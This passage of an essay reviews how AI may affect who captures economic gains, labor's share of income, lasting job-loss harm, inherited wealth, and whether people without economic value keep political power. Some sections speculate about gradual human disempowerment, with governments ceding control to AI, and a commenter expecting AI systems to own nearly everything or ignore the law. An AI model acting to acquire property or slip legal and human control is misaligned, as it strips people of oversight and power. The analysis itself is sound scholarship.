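Suppose a law firm pays $100,000 a year to have contracts checked, and AI can do the same work with $1,000 of computing. If only one company sells such an AI, it can charge almost $100,000. If two companies sell equally good ones, each will undercut the other until the price is close to $1,000, and the law firm keeps the rest. If law firms also compete, their clients end up with most of the saving.

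Reality is probably somewhere in between, with one AI somewhat better than the others. If a model anyone can download does the job for the same $1,000 of computing but makes mistakes that cost the firm $5,000 a year, the leading company can charge up to $6,000. Its profit depends on how much better its AI is, and hardly at all on how much the firm used to pay people.

For ordinary work, this suggests that AI developers will struggle to keep most of the gains. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are some months behind the leading ones. Epoch AI found that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year, so a customer who is satisfied with today's best model will soon be able to get the equivalent for much less.

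An AI company's lead of a few months is worth much more when its customers are competing with rivals. Trammell lists lawsuits, hacking, marketing and war among the activities where success depends on having more or better resources than a rival. A company facing a billion-dollar lawsuit will not want an older AI than the other side has. This spending may never reach a natural limit, and much of it could go to whoever sells the best model. The lead might also grow if the leading AI company can use its AI to speed up its own research.

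Competition between developers pushes the price of AI toward the cost of running it, but that cost includes whatever chipmakers and cloud companies can charge, so competition does not remove their profits. A handful of firms dominate these earlier stages of the supply chain. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the world's advanced chips, and ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print their finest patterns. Roytburg (2026), in *‘I don’t think there’s a floor’*, reports that American net imports of large computers, mainly AI servers, were running at $450 billion a year by the summer of 2026, up from about $50 billion a year through 2023.

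Past technologies offer little reason to expect that AI developers will receive most of the gains. Trammell and Patel note that the profits from a new technology have mostly gone to owners of the things that complement it, though its developers did tend to do better than the average firm. Railroads, for example, enriched people with goods to ship more than they enriched the railroad companies. With AI, the main beneficiaries might be owners of electricity supplies, mineral deposits, patents or well-known brands.

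The economist Garett Jones takes this idea to its extreme, suggesting that AI could make capital so abundant that it is "unpriced like air" (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Garett Jones*, 2026). Its owners would then earn nothing. The blog calls this a thought experiment rather than a prediction. Investors would stop building machines well before that point, because the machines would no longer cover their cost. Still, Jones is right that owning something extremely useful does not guarantee a high income.

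Competition between AI companies would lower prices and make the companies' owners less rich, but it would not restore the wages that workers lost. Someone who used to check contracts for a living would get cheaper legal advice but would still be without a salary. Lower prices help people in proportion to how much they have to spend, so a pension or a government payment would buy more, but a person with no income would not benefit.

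The gains might also spread later. Gregory Daco, the chief economist of the consultancy EY-Parthenon, told Roytburg that large firms usually capture the gains from a new technology at first. In the 1990s, a few companies invested early in computing and took the early profits. Cheaper software then raised productivity elsewhere, and wages rose in turn. Workers benefited then because businesses needed them to use the software, but businesses might not need workers to use AI.

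### What the national accounts show

American workers' share of income was 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947, by the most widely quoted measure (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). The share was around 63 percent for much of the late 20th century, according to *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026) on the New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics. Another measure, pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income, fell to 49.6 percent in the third quarter. By that measure, 2026 is on course to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026).

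Owners receive only part of the income that does not go to workers. *Capital Is Not Taking Half of America's Income*, by DiSalvo and York, breaks down each dollar of gross income in the second quarter of 2026. The article was published by the Tax Foundation, a think tank that generally favors lower taxes on investment. Workers got 50.4 cents. Almost 17 cents replaced worn-out buildings, equipment and software, and about 10 cents went to the government in taxes on sales, imports, property and corporate profits. Profits after tax, interest and rent came to nearly 17 cents. The other 6.7 cents went to people who run their own unincorporated businesses, and it is hard to separate their pay for work from the return on what they own.

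DiSalvo and York prefer to leave out depreciation and these taxes, since no household can spend them. The choice makes a large difference:

| Measure of labor's share | Latest figure | Earlier figures |
|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Labor Statistics, businesses other than farms | 52.8% | About 63% in the late 20th century |
| Pay and benefits as a share of gross income | 49.6% | Above half in every year since 1929 |
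| Pay and benefits as a share of net income | 68.3% | About 69% in the late 1940s, 75% in the 1970s |

DiSalvo and York conclude that labor's share has made a "round trip" and is back where it was after World War II. This is true of employees' pay, but it leaves out the self-employed, who received about 18 percent of net income in the late 1940s, much of it from farming, and now receive about 9 percent. DiSalvo and York think this income is mostly a reward for work. If all of it counts as labor income, labor's share has fallen from about 87 percent in the late 1940s to 77 percent today. The rest, which clearly goes to capital, has risen from 13 percent to almost 23 percent, with more than half of the increase since 2000. The headlines therefore exaggerate how much owners receive, but owners' share has grown a lot even by this measure.

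AI will make the usual measures of labor's share of income harder to interpret. If companies buy hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of servers that lose 30 percent of their value a year, more of gross income must be spent replacing them. Labor's share of gross income would then fall even if owners were no richer.

Software causes a different problem. Imagine a firm that sells $100 of goods and pays $70 in wages, including $10 to programmers who write software for the firm's own use. If statisticians treat the software as a running cost, output is $100 and labor's share is 70 percent. If they treat it as an investment, the $10 of software counts as output too, so output is $110 and labor's share is 64 percent, even though nobody's pay has changed. *Alternative Facts Regarding the Labor Share* (Atkeson 2020) examines how assumptions about such investments affect both the labor share and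 estimates of how far firms' prices exceed their costs. American statisticians began to count software as investment in 1999 and research in 2013. In a purely accounting sense, the treatment of such assets can explain the whole fall in the American labor share recorded before the pandemic. The fall still matters because the firm's owners keep the software and whatever it earns.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, doubts that shareholders are gaining at workers' expense. ITIF's *The False Panic Over Workers Declining Share of Income* (2026) finds that dividends and interest payments by private businesses grew 52 percent between early 2015 and early 2026, while the income of households and government grew 72 percent. Most of the growth in corporate profits came from money that companies kept to reinvest, which rose 168 percent. But shareholders own these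 companies and usually benefit from the reinvested money through a higher share price, so the slower growth in dividends and interest is weak evidence that they are falling behind.

Very little of the decline so far can be due to AI. The labor share began its long fall in the early 2000s, and in DiSalvo and York's figures the capital share jumped most in 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Daco told Roytburg that most of the recent productivity gains also predate the AI boom. Liberty Street Economics found that the post-pandemic fall of 1.6 percentage points happened within industries, as earlier falls did, and followed a similar path to recoveries before 2000. In those recoveries, labor's share rose again late in the expansion. If it does not rise this time, there will be a stronger case that something new is happening. The economist Jared Bernstein does not expect the share to recover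 soon. He points out in *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?* that it has fallen during a period of low unemployment, when workers would normally have the bargaining power to raise it.

AI could lower wages even without replacing anyone. Krugman argues that spending on data centers is crowding out investment in housing, factories and most other things. Data centers use an enormous amount of capital and employ very few people, so the shift reduces overall demand for workers. He expects this to slow wage growth and perhaps lower wages, but not to cause mass unemployment. Meanwhile, owners of American corporations outside finance were still earning a higher return on capital than the historical norm in early 2026, according to analysts quoted in Axios' *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026).

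### People who are rich in both ways

The division between workers and owners is less clear at the top than it used to be. In *The End Of Upward Mobility*, an essay in the magazine Noema, Milanović and Gilman (2026) argue that managers became capitalists, rather than taking over from them as the political theorist James Burnham predicted in 1941. The economist Branko Milanović calls this "homoploutia", from the Greek for "same" and "wealth".

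Milanović and Gilman count people as homoploutic if they are in the top tenth for income from work, for income from capital and for total income. About 30 percent of the richest tenth of Americans qualify, which is 3 percent of the population. The proportion has risen steadily since the early 1980s. In Mexico the proportion is below 1 percent, because most rich people there do not work for a wage, and well-paid doctors and lawyers do not own enough to be among the top capitalists.

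In the essay, which appeared in Italian as *La classe dominante ai tempi dell’intelligenza artificiale* (2026), Milanović and Gilman report that 60 percent of American households have negligible income from capital. Members of the homoploutic class, by contrast, receive about $20,500 each from capital on top of their salaries, or more than $80,000 for a family of four. Having both protects them, because they can live on savings if they lose a job and on their salary if the stock market has a bad year.

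AI threatens the salary half of that protection. In an earlier post, *Sketching the new dysto-utopian world with massive presence of artificial intelligence*, Milanović expected AI to raise total profits and make some of its owners extraordinarily rich. If AI took over the work of two lawyers with the same salary, the one who had invested for 20 years would still have $80,000 a year in investment income, and perhaps much more if returns rose. The one who had spent the money on a large house and private schools would be much closer to the 60 percent of households that already depend almost entirely on wages, pensions and public benefits.

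## What would make the division permanent

A "permanent" division could mean that people who lose their work to AI never recover (a lifelong division), that their descendants also remain without work or property (a hereditary one), or that no society could undo the division even if most people wanted to (an irreversible one). A lawyer who never works again after losing her job to AI might still have children who prosper, and if they cannot, a later government might change the rules. Economists have studied lifelong losses for decades, but the case for a hereditary or irreversible division rests mostly on theory.

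### When technology eliminates a job

Two Goldman Sachs economists tracked more than 20,000 Americans and identified those who had lost jobs in the occupations where technology reduced employment most in each decade since 1980. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman just looked at 40 years of data on the ‘scarring’ effects* that these workers' real earnings grew nearly 10 percentage points less over the following ten years than those of people who had never lost a job in this way, and 5 points less than those of people who had lost other kinds of jobs. Those who lost a job between 25 and 35 bought homes later and built up less wealth.

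Braxton and Taska (2023), in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, attribute 45 percent of the fall in earnings after job loss to technological change. They used online job advertisements to measure how fast employers' computer and software requirements grew in each occupation, as they describe in a short Stone Centre account of the same title. Earnings fell most for workers who lost jobs in occupations where these requirements had grown fastest. A laid-off bookkeeper, for example, may find that new bookkeeping jobs require software she has never used, and move to a lower-paid occupation where her old skills are enough.

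Losing a job reduces later earnings much more when many people are looking for work. Davis and von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, used American social security records to estimate how much pay men lost over the 20 years after a mass layoff. They lost a total of 1.4 years of their old pay if national unemployment was below 6 percent at the time of the layoff, and 2.8 years if it was above 8 percent. If AI eliminated many jobs at once, the larger figure would probably be the better guide.

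Averages like these hide very different experiences. *Revisiting the consequences of job displacement* (Hanushek, Janssen and colleagues, 2025) studied everyone who lost a job when a firm closed in West Germany between 2000 and 2005. Earlier research had found lasting average losses of 15 to 25 percent. The new study found that the most common loss over five years was only about three months' pay, and that roughly a quarter of workers ended up better off. A minority with catastrophic losses made the average worse. The workers who recovered changed occupation, industry or region immediately, while the worst affected spent long periods unemployed and then moved between unstable jobs. People of similar age and education who had done the same job at the same firm ended up in both groups, so the difference may have been luck or some quality that the records do not capture.

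Even education does not reliably predict who will lose the most. In the Goldman study, younger, college-educated and urban workers lost about half as much as others. But the Chicago Fed's *Costs of Job Displacement* found that, ten years after losing a job, people with a bachelor's degree earned 36 percent less than similar people who had kept their jobs. For people without a bachelor's degree, the gap was 18 percent.

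In the most recent American figures, most people who lost long-held jobs found work again, but often for less money. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026), between 2023 and 2025, 3.3 million people lost jobs they had held for at least three years. By January 2026, 66 percent of them were working again, 18 percent were unemployed and 16 percent had left the labor force. Among those who went from one full-time job to another, about 49 percent earned at least as much as before, down from 62 percent two years earlier. The survey does not identify jobs lost to AI, and a weaker job market could explain the drop.

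Technological change therefore does cause lifelong losses, but they are mostly losses of pay. Someone who earns 10 percent less than she otherwise would have can still do work that others will pay for. The minority who never find steady work again are much closer to a "permanent underclass".

### Places that recovered and workers who did not

After China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, its exports eliminated many jobs in American towns that made furniture, textiles and electronics. In *Places versus people*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025) compared areas that faced different amounts of this competition and followed their workers until 2019. An increase in exposure of one standard deviation, a measure of how much exposure varied between areas, eliminated about one in seven manufacturing jobs. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *How the China trade shock impacted U.S.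 manufacturing workers and labor markets*, a summary by the same researchers, adds that more than a third of manufacturing workers faced an increase at least that large.

By 2013, new jobs outside manufacturing had replaced all the lost ones, but different people held them. Most of the new workers had been children in 2000 or were immigrants taking their first American job. They worked in shops, restaurants, schools and doctors' offices, and about two-thirds of the net growth in jobs was in the lowest-paid third.

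Few of the original factory workers made the same move. Most stayed in manufacturing until they retired, and they became less likely to leave the area. For each standard deviation of exposure, their employment rate had fallen by almost one percentage point by 2010. It had mostly caught up by 2019, but their earnings had not. Only the workers who started in the best-paid third came close to regaining their position.

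As with the telephone operators, the labor market adjusted mainly because new people entered it, which suggests that the damage was closer to lifelong than inherited. But many of the people who filled the new jobs came from elsewhere, so those jobs do not show that the factory workers' own children did well. The summary also cites research showing that children in these areas became more likely to grow up in poor, single-parent households.

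Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2021), in *On the Persistence of the China Shock*, found that average real income fell in a substantial fraction of local areas, even with generous estimates of what consumers gained from cheaper Chinese imports. AI could likewise leave some places worse off even if it makes services cheaper.

The towns recovered because Chinese factories could not replace local jobs in North Carolina such as serving lunch or teaching. If AI and robots could do those jobs as well, the next generation would have no other work to move into, and losses that lasted their parents' lifetimes could pass to them.

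### Inheritance when nobody earns a wage

Milanović and Gilman report that mobility between generations in the United States has fallen since the early 1980s while income inequality has risen, though the timing does not show whether either caused the other. The Chicago Fed found that people with high-income and low-income parents had similar earnings losses after losing a job, although an earlier Finnish study found a large difference. Even when the losses are similar, wealthy parents can help their children with expenses such as rent.

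Trammell and Patel give several reasons why large fortunes do not last indefinitely. Heirs sometimes squander them. New companies take customers from old ones, enriching founders at the expense of existing owners. Young people who inherit nothing can save part of their wages and own capital by the time they retire. Trammell and Patel also cite research suggesting that about half of what people leave to their heirs is money they would have spent if they had lived longer.

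Full automation would remove two of these limits. Without wages, young people could save only what someone gave them. A child's eventual wealth would depend on how much the parents had per child and how much of it they passed on. Talent, education and hard work would hardly matter. New companies would still appear, but if AI founded and ran them, most of the profit would go to whoever owned the AI and supplied the money. A rich family would then lose its position mainly by squandering its wealth.

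Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World Than* describes the simplest version of this future, in which everyone has equally good AI investment advice and earns the same return. Every fortune grows at the same rate, so each family's share of total wealth stays fixed. Trammell and Patel expect shares to diverge because saving rates and returns would differ. They expect nearly all wealth to eventually belong to people who start out richest, save the most, take the right amount of risk, and bind themselves and their heirs to keep doing so.

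The Kelly rule gives the right amount of risk for making wealth grow as fast as possible in the long run. Suppose an investment is equally likely to double or halve the money put into it. Someone who invests everything each time is back where she started after equal numbers of successes and failures. Someone who invests half her wealth each time, which is the amount the rule gives, gains 50 percent from a success and loses 25 percent from a failure, so one of each leaves her 12.5 percent ahead. After 20 successes and 20 failures, she has more than ten times her original wealth.

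Trammell and Patel say that a family that splurged its fortune would find it "essentially impossible" to recover. To see when this is true, suppose that capital earns 20 percent a year and that other owners spend a quarter of this income and reinvest the rest. Their wealth grows by 15 percent a year. A family spends part of its fortune, regrets it, and from then on reinvests everything it earns:

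| Part of the fortune spent | Years until the family is as rich as before | Years until it regains its share of all wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 4 | 16 |
| 90 percent | 13 | 54 |
| 99 percent | 25 | 108 |
| All of it | Never | Never |

The family also needs something to live on, so recovery would take longer. If other owners reinvested everything too, the family would never regain its former share. But it would still be as rich as before within a few years or decades, unless it had spent everything. Today, even a bankrupt heir can get a job and start again, but without wages, such an heir would have nothing to save.

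"Essentially impossible" is therefore too strong for most rich families, but accurate for people who start with no property and no income to spare. Even they might escape dependence if a government or charity gave them slightly more than they needed. Someone who saved $1,000 a year at a 20 percent return would have about $1.2 million after 30 years. That would be a negligible share of the world's wealth, but it could be enough to live on without depending on anyone, provided small savers could earn such returns and land prices had not risen just as fast.

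### What has broken up old fortunes

Trammell and Patel describe what would happen if governments did nothing. They want governments to tax capital heavily, and they think democracies could survive full automation. A division that would be hereditary by default is permanent only if nothing can interrupt it, and several things have interrupted earlier divisions.

For centuries, landowners used the fee tail to keep estates in the family forever. It required an estate to pass down the family line and stopped any heir from selling it. Trammell and Patel note that legislatures in most Western countries abolished it one or two centuries ago. Family trusts now do something similar by leaving descendants an income without the right to spend the fortune itself. Charitable foundations can also last a very long time. American foundations generally have to spend at least 5 percent of their assets a year,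 but this would hardly slow their growth if capital earned 20 percent.

AI could make a founder's trust harder to escape. A human trustee may be persuaded to make an exception, whereas an AI trustee could still be following the founder's instructions centuries later. Owners might also live much longer. Death currently splits fortunes among heirs, triggers inheritance taxes and puts people with different ideas in charge, and an owner who never died would avoid all of this. However, a court can cancel a trust even if an AI manages it, and a government can take property no matter who manages it or how long its owner lives.

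War and revolution have destroyed fortunes more abruptly. The Russian Revolution wiped out the property of a whole ruling class within a few years. An automated army could make such a revolution much less likely, because soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd and robots might not refuse. Automated enforcement could therefore protect an unpopular division of property from the people who want to change it, which makes it a more serious threat than binding trusts. But it would protect whoever commanded the robots, who might not be the property's owners.

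New technology has also created new elites. The Industrial Revolution moved wealth and eventually political power from landowning aristocrats to a middle class of merchants and manufacturers, who built and owned most of the new industries. Under full automation, existing owners' machines would develop the next technology, so its profits might stay in the same families.

A commenter on Trammell and Patel's essay doubts that today's owners of capital will stay on top. The commenter argues that rapid change creates new kinds of capital, and that existing owners cannot buy a share of everything in advance because they do not know what will become valuable. The commenter expects AI systems to know more than human investors and to end up owning nearly everything themselves. That would require the law to let AI own property, or AI to become able to ignore the law.

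Predictions about the next ruling class also have a poor record. Burnham presented the rise of the managers as an observable fact and thought private property was disappearing. Milanović and Gilman point out that by the 1980s Americans were more committed to private property than ever. Burnham had assumed that the trends of the 1930s would continue, and people who predict a permanent order from a few years of AI progress could be making the same mistake.

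### Whether owners would be safe

In the memes, people who own enough before it becomes too late to build wealth will be secure. In June 2026 the blogger Fernando Borretti argued in *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass* that they would lose their position too, including billionaires and the heads of AI companies.

Borretti assumes full automation and pictures society as a pyramid, with machines at the bottom doing all the work, the state at the top enforcing property rights, and a thin layer of shareholders between them who receive the profits but contribute nothing. Aristocrats once supplied the state with officers and administrators, but machines could fill those positions too. Shareholders would have "no autonomous political power, no army, no economic value", and their wealth would depend entirely on the state's willingness to recognize it.

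In a major war, the state would want the owners' factories and aircraft. If the owners objected, it could arrest them and transfer their shares. Today a government that did this would frighten the people who run companies and invent things, and the economy would suffer. Obedient AI would keep working for its new owner, so the state could seize property with almost no economic loss.

Officials would be the next to lose power. They need sleep, can draw on far less knowledge than an AI, and take hours over decisions it could make in seconds. A country that left its defense to AI would therefore have an advantage over one that relied on human generals. Borretti expects competition between states to favor those that give humans the least control, until presidents and ministers only approve choices that machines have prepared. He argues that people would lose control even if the AI remained obedient,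 because they could no longer resist it if it changed.

*Against the Permanent Underclass*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reaches a similar practical conclusion by listing possible futures. "Grab the bag", meaning to amass money while one can, is not a reliable route to safety in any of them.

Borretti's argument that owners would be expropriated assumes full automation, and also that the state and the owners are separate groups with conflicting interests. He recognizes that the second assumption is the main point of disagreement, and says the rich have less political power than people think. But officials may own shares themselves, and owners may fund their campaigns or hold office. Being useless to the state is also not enough to make someone a target. Retired people who live on dividends do no work for the state, yet governments rarely confiscate their savings. Even in the Second World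 War, Britain and the United States generally paid for the property they requisitioned. Borretti would reply that both governments still needed their citizens' cooperation. That is true, so we cannot learn from history what a government would do without that need.

Borretti's prediction about officials depends on rivalry between states. If the leading powers agreed to keep people in charge of their armies and could check each other's compliance, no country would have to hand over control to keep up. Such an agreement would be difficult, because each side would gain by cheating. Borretti also concedes that an economy where people and AI work together might outperform one run by AI alone, because of comparative advantage. But comparative advantage does not guarantee people a living wage or a place in government.

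If Borretti is right, the division between owners and everyone else would be temporary. Nearly all humans would end up dependent on machines or on whoever still controlled them, and owning shares in an AI company would at most delay this. His argument also weakens the idea that nobody could take wealth back from the owners. A state that could seize the whole AI economy by changing some entries in a database could just as easily share it among its citizens, if they still had the power to make it do so.

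## Whether people without economic value keep political power

If AI took most people's jobs in a democracy, they would still have their votes, and together they would be a large majority. They could elect a government that taxed the owners of the machines and shared out the money. People who predict a permanent underclass think this power would disappear along with the wages. Their argument has three steps:

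1. Rulers and rich elites share power with people whose work, taxes or military service they need.
2. AI will end that need.
3. Rulers and elites will then take the power back, or leave people with votes that change very little.

### Why elites gave people the vote

The first step comes mainly from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who set it out most fully in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006). They imagine a rich elite that governs a poor majority. Most of the time the majority can do little, but occasionally, such as during a recession, it is able to revolt. The elite can respond with force, with concessions such as cheaper bread, or by extending the vote. The elite loses least by making concessions, but people have little reason to trust them, because the elite can cancel them once the danger of revolt has passed. The vote lets people defend what they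 have won after that. Earl Grey, the prime minister behind Britain's electoral reform of 1832, reportedly said its purpose was "to prevent the necessity of revolution".

Elites had other reasons too, according to *Tearing at the Seams* (von Knebel, 2026), a review of research on how democracies arise and survive. States needed large armies of willing soldiers, and most European countries that adopted universal suffrage did so around the time of a major war. Wars were also expensive, and people who had to pay higher taxes demanded a say in return. Industrialists came to need educated workers, so the public schooling that voters wanted began to benefit the rich as well.

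Von Knebel doubts that fear of revolt was the main reason, because countries where many citizens own guns are not noticeably more likely to be democracies. Libyans had 15.5 guns per 100 people in 2007, but it took NATO aircraft to bring down Muammar al-Qaddafi. But gun ownership is a poor measure of what a government has to fear, since largely unarmed crowds brought down the governments of East Germany and Czechoslovakia in 1989.

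Being economically needed has never been enough by itself to give people political power. British factory owners depended on their workers for decades before most working men could vote, and American planters depended entirely on enslaved people who had no rights. Workers gain economic leverage only when they can withhold their work together and survive the response. This slightly weakens the first step of the argument, because workers also needed something else, such as the freedom to organize.

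### What automation would change

Trammell and Patel, who reject the conclusion, credit the researcher Ben Garfinkel with applying Acemoglu and Robinson's theory to automation in 2021. An invented example shows how the elite's calculation could change. Suppose the elite has an income of 100 a year and can either accept democracy or suppress it:

| Yearly cost to the elite | Industrial economy | Automated economy |
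|---|---|---|
| Taxes, if it accepts democracy | 20 | 50 |
| Police and soldiers, if it refuses | 10 | 5 |
| Output lost to strikes and unrest, if it refuses | 25 | 0 |

In the industrial economy, democracy costs the elite 20 and repression costs 35, so the elite accepts democracy. In the automated economy, democracy costs 50 and repression costs 5, so it chooses repression. Democracy costs more because voters without wages want more from the owners, and repression costs less because machines do much of the policing and strikes have no effect when nobody is working.

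Garfinkel also notes that states have existed for about 5,000 years and that nearly all of them were dictatorships until the last two centuries. The trend toward democracy is so recent that it could easily reverse, but it could also last, as the spread of Christianity and Islam has, so the historical record alone is weak evidence either way.

Amodei makes the same argument in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He writes that democracy is "ultimately backstopped" by the economy's need for the whole population, and that without this leverage its "implicit social contract" may stop working. He treats this as a separate danger from a government that uses AI to subdue its citizens by force. A small group could become so rich that it effectively controlled policy while elections continued.

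The most detailed account is by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, who argue that people could lose control of their governments without anyone seizing power. They consider three things that states now need from people:

- **Taxes.** A government that lives on taxes from workers gains when its people are healthy, educated and productive. If most of its revenue came from AI companies, it would gain more by looking after those companies.
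- **Security forces.** Soldiers and police officers can refuse orders, and a government that mistreats the families they come from may lose their loyalty. Automated forces would remove both limits, and AI surveillance could help the government stop a protest before it began.
- **Law and administration.** Officials and judges use their own judgment when they apply rules. If AI did this work, legislation could also become too complicated for citizens to understand or challenge.

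Borretti also argues that rivalry between states would push governments in this direction even if nobody wanted the result. Elections might continue, but politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing ones mean, so the winners would decide less and less.

One objection to using Acemoglu and Robinson's theory to predict the future is that it explains why elites grant the vote, whereas people in today's democracies already have it, and somebody would have to risk abolishing it. In the scenario that Kulveit and colleagues describe, nobody needs to take that risk, because people can lose power while elections continue. This makes their prediction harder to test, since a country could keep free elections for decades and still count as an example. They propose some measurements that would help, such as the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly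 by AI.

Rich democracies may also be more stable than the argument assumes. Research that von Knebel cites found that economic development makes a country less likely to start sliding toward autocracy but does not protect it once the slide has begun, and that only about a fifth of democracies that start to slide avoid a breakdown. Boix (2021), in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, suggests that growth and democratic governments' ability to respond may soften AI's effects. AI could make countries far richer, but all rich democracies so far have also needed their workers, so their record cannot show whether wealth or the need for workers protected them.

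The effect of mobile wealth is just as unclear. Elites have less to fear from voters if they can move their money abroad, because governments then can't tax them as heavily. Von Knebel expects AI wealth to be hard to move, like oil fields. Trammell and Patel expect the reverse, because a factory that needs no workers can go almost anywhere. If they are right, owners might tolerate democracy because voters could take so little from them, and people would keep their votes without gaining much to live on.

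### Oil states

No country has yet stopped needing its people, so writers on this subject usually look at oil states as the closest comparison. *AI Risk and the Resource Curse* describes how a ruler can hire foreign contractors to pump the oil, sell it, and spend the money on security forces. Most of the population adds little to the ruler's income, so the ruler has little reason to educate people or respect their rights. In 2025, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine named the AI version the "intelligence curse". They expect it to be worse than the resource curse, because oil states still need human soldiers and officials and will eventually run out of oil.

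The political scientist Michael Ross tested the link between oil wealth and authoritarian rule in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. Countries that relied more on oil exports tended to be more authoritarian, even after he accounted for differences such as income. The pattern also appeared outside the Middle East and for other minerals. Ross found some support for three explanations, all of which could also apply to AI: governments with oil money can keep taxes low and buy off opponents, they can afford stronger security forces, and growth based on oil does not bring the education and skilled jobs that help people organize.

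Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo reached a contrary result in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They objected that comparing different countries confuses the effect of oil with the effects of other differences between them. A badly governed country may rely on oil because no other industry can succeed there, and it may be a dictatorship for the same reasons. Haber and Menaldo instead followed countries over time, using data from as early as 1800. Countries did not become more authoritarian as they came to rely more on oil and minerals, and some estimates suggested that they became more democratic.

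In 2014, Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied that the long period Haber and Menaldo studied combined two eras. Until the 1970s, foreign companies took much of the profit from oil in poor countries. Then governments nationalized the industry and received the money themselves. When Andersen and Ross reanalyzed the same data, they found that oil made transitions to democracy less likely only after that change.

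This seems the best reading of the evidence, and it makes the comparison with AI less direct. Saudi Arabia's government owns the country's oil company, whereas private companies collect most of the income from AI. A government that depended on taxing those companies would need their cooperation more than its citizens', so the companies might gain the leverage that workers lost. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Taxes on companies supplied about 11.5 percent of revenue in the average rich country in 2022, while oil supplies roughly 30 percent in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. By this measure, most rich countries are still far from resembling an oil state.

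Norway is the standard counterexample. It had been a stable democracy with a capable civil service for more than half a century when it found oil, and it has remained one. By 2025 the fund in which the state invests its oil money was worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 for each Norwegian. A 2019 study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not, which suggests that Norway is not just a lucky exception. Oil seems to keep dictators in power more than it destroys democracies, which is encouraging for the United States and Europe. But Norway still gets most of its revenue from other sources and needs its people as workers, taxpayers and conscripts. Its example shows that a democracy can handle a huge income that requires little labor, but it doesn't show what happens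 when a country needs no labor at all.

Oil money can also reach people who have no power. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea, which had similar oil and gas income per person, a little over $8,000 a year between 1995 and 2014. A single autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 deaths per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained extremely poor while the president's circle kept the money. Eibl and Hertog attribute such differences to rulers' fear of revolt. Oman's rulers faced a serious rebellion in the 1960s and 1970s and spent money on the population to prevent another. Omanis became much healthier and better educated, but they could not vote their sultan out, so they depended on him to keep thinking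 the spending was worthwhile.

Economic value and political power are even more clearly separate in Qatar. Foreigners make up nearly nine-tenths of the population and do almost all the work in private companies. The economy would stop without them, yet they have no political rights, and an employer can replace any one of them. The economy could mostly do without the labor of Qatari citizens, but they receive free health care and well-paid government jobs, though they cannot choose their ruler either. These citizens are probably the closest example today of a population that lives comfortably on what others choose to give it.

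### Pensioners

Retired people in democracies are harder to reconcile with the argument. They produce little for the market, but politicians are reluctant to cut their pensions. In the United States they also vote much more reliably than the young. The political scientist Andrea Louise Campbell argued in *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003) that Social Security, the American public pension, helped cause this by giving older people the money and free time to take part in politics, as well as a benefit to defend. On this account, a payment that people receive as a right can increase their political power.

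Pensioners, however, have allies who work. Many workers support pensions because they expect to collect one, or because they would otherwise have to support their parents. Many also believe that retired people earned the money through their contributions. People who had never held a job could not claim to have earned their support this way, and if there were no jobs, there would be no workers who expected to need the same help later.

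The American welfare program for poor families with children lacked such allies. Few voters expected to need it, and many thought its recipients should be working. In 1996 Congress replaced it with a program that set time limits and work requirements, but left Social Security alone. This suggests that pensioners' security depends partly on workers who expect to be pensioners themselves one day.

People displaced by AI would have an advantage over both groups because they would be a majority. They would not need workers' sympathy, only a government that kept counting their votes and obeying the result. Pensioners have never had to secure such a government themselves. If a president canceled an election today, nearly all the officials, judges and soldiers who could refuse to go along would be of working age. Pensioners' influence is therefore good evidence that people without economic value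 can do well in a functioning democracy, but weak evidence that the democracy would keep functioning if machines held those positions.

### Whether laws merely follow ownership

Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, objects to predicting who will hold power directly from who owns the machines. Krier argues that laws and institutions respond to economic change rather than simply approving whatever pattern of ownership results.

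American history offers some support for the idea that governments can limit the power of concentrated wealth. Large fortunes grew in the late 19th century, but Congress passed a law against monopolies in 1890, and a constitutional amendment in 1913 allowed it to tax incomes. Property is a set of legal rights, and legislatures have often changed what owners may do with it, as they did when they abolished the fee tail, which kept land within a family.

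Supporters of the three-step argument can reply that legislatures acted while workers could stop the railways. Yet some reforms helped people without that leverage. Parliaments restricted child labor although factory children could hardly organize a strike, and later gave disabled people rights that many employers opposed. These reforms suggest that voters and officials can act from sympathy or principle, but those voters and officials had economic leverage of their own. The disagreement is over whether institutions would keep responding once neither the people in need nor their sympathizers had such leverage.

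Krier's objection is most convincing for the years before full automation, when people could still use their power to write protections into law. If wages peak shortly before they collapse, as in Korinek and Suh's model, workers who could do the remaining human tasks would have unusually strong bargaining power at the peak. But they might see little reason to use it, because they would be earning more than ever.

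Kulveit and colleagues also warn that if people live on government payments, the government gains economic leverage over them just as they lose theirs over it. Redistribution could replace lost income while making people more dependent on their political institutions. Pensioners already depend on government payments and have mostly been safe, so the warning matters mainly if those institutions are weakening for other reasons.

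### The power to disrupt

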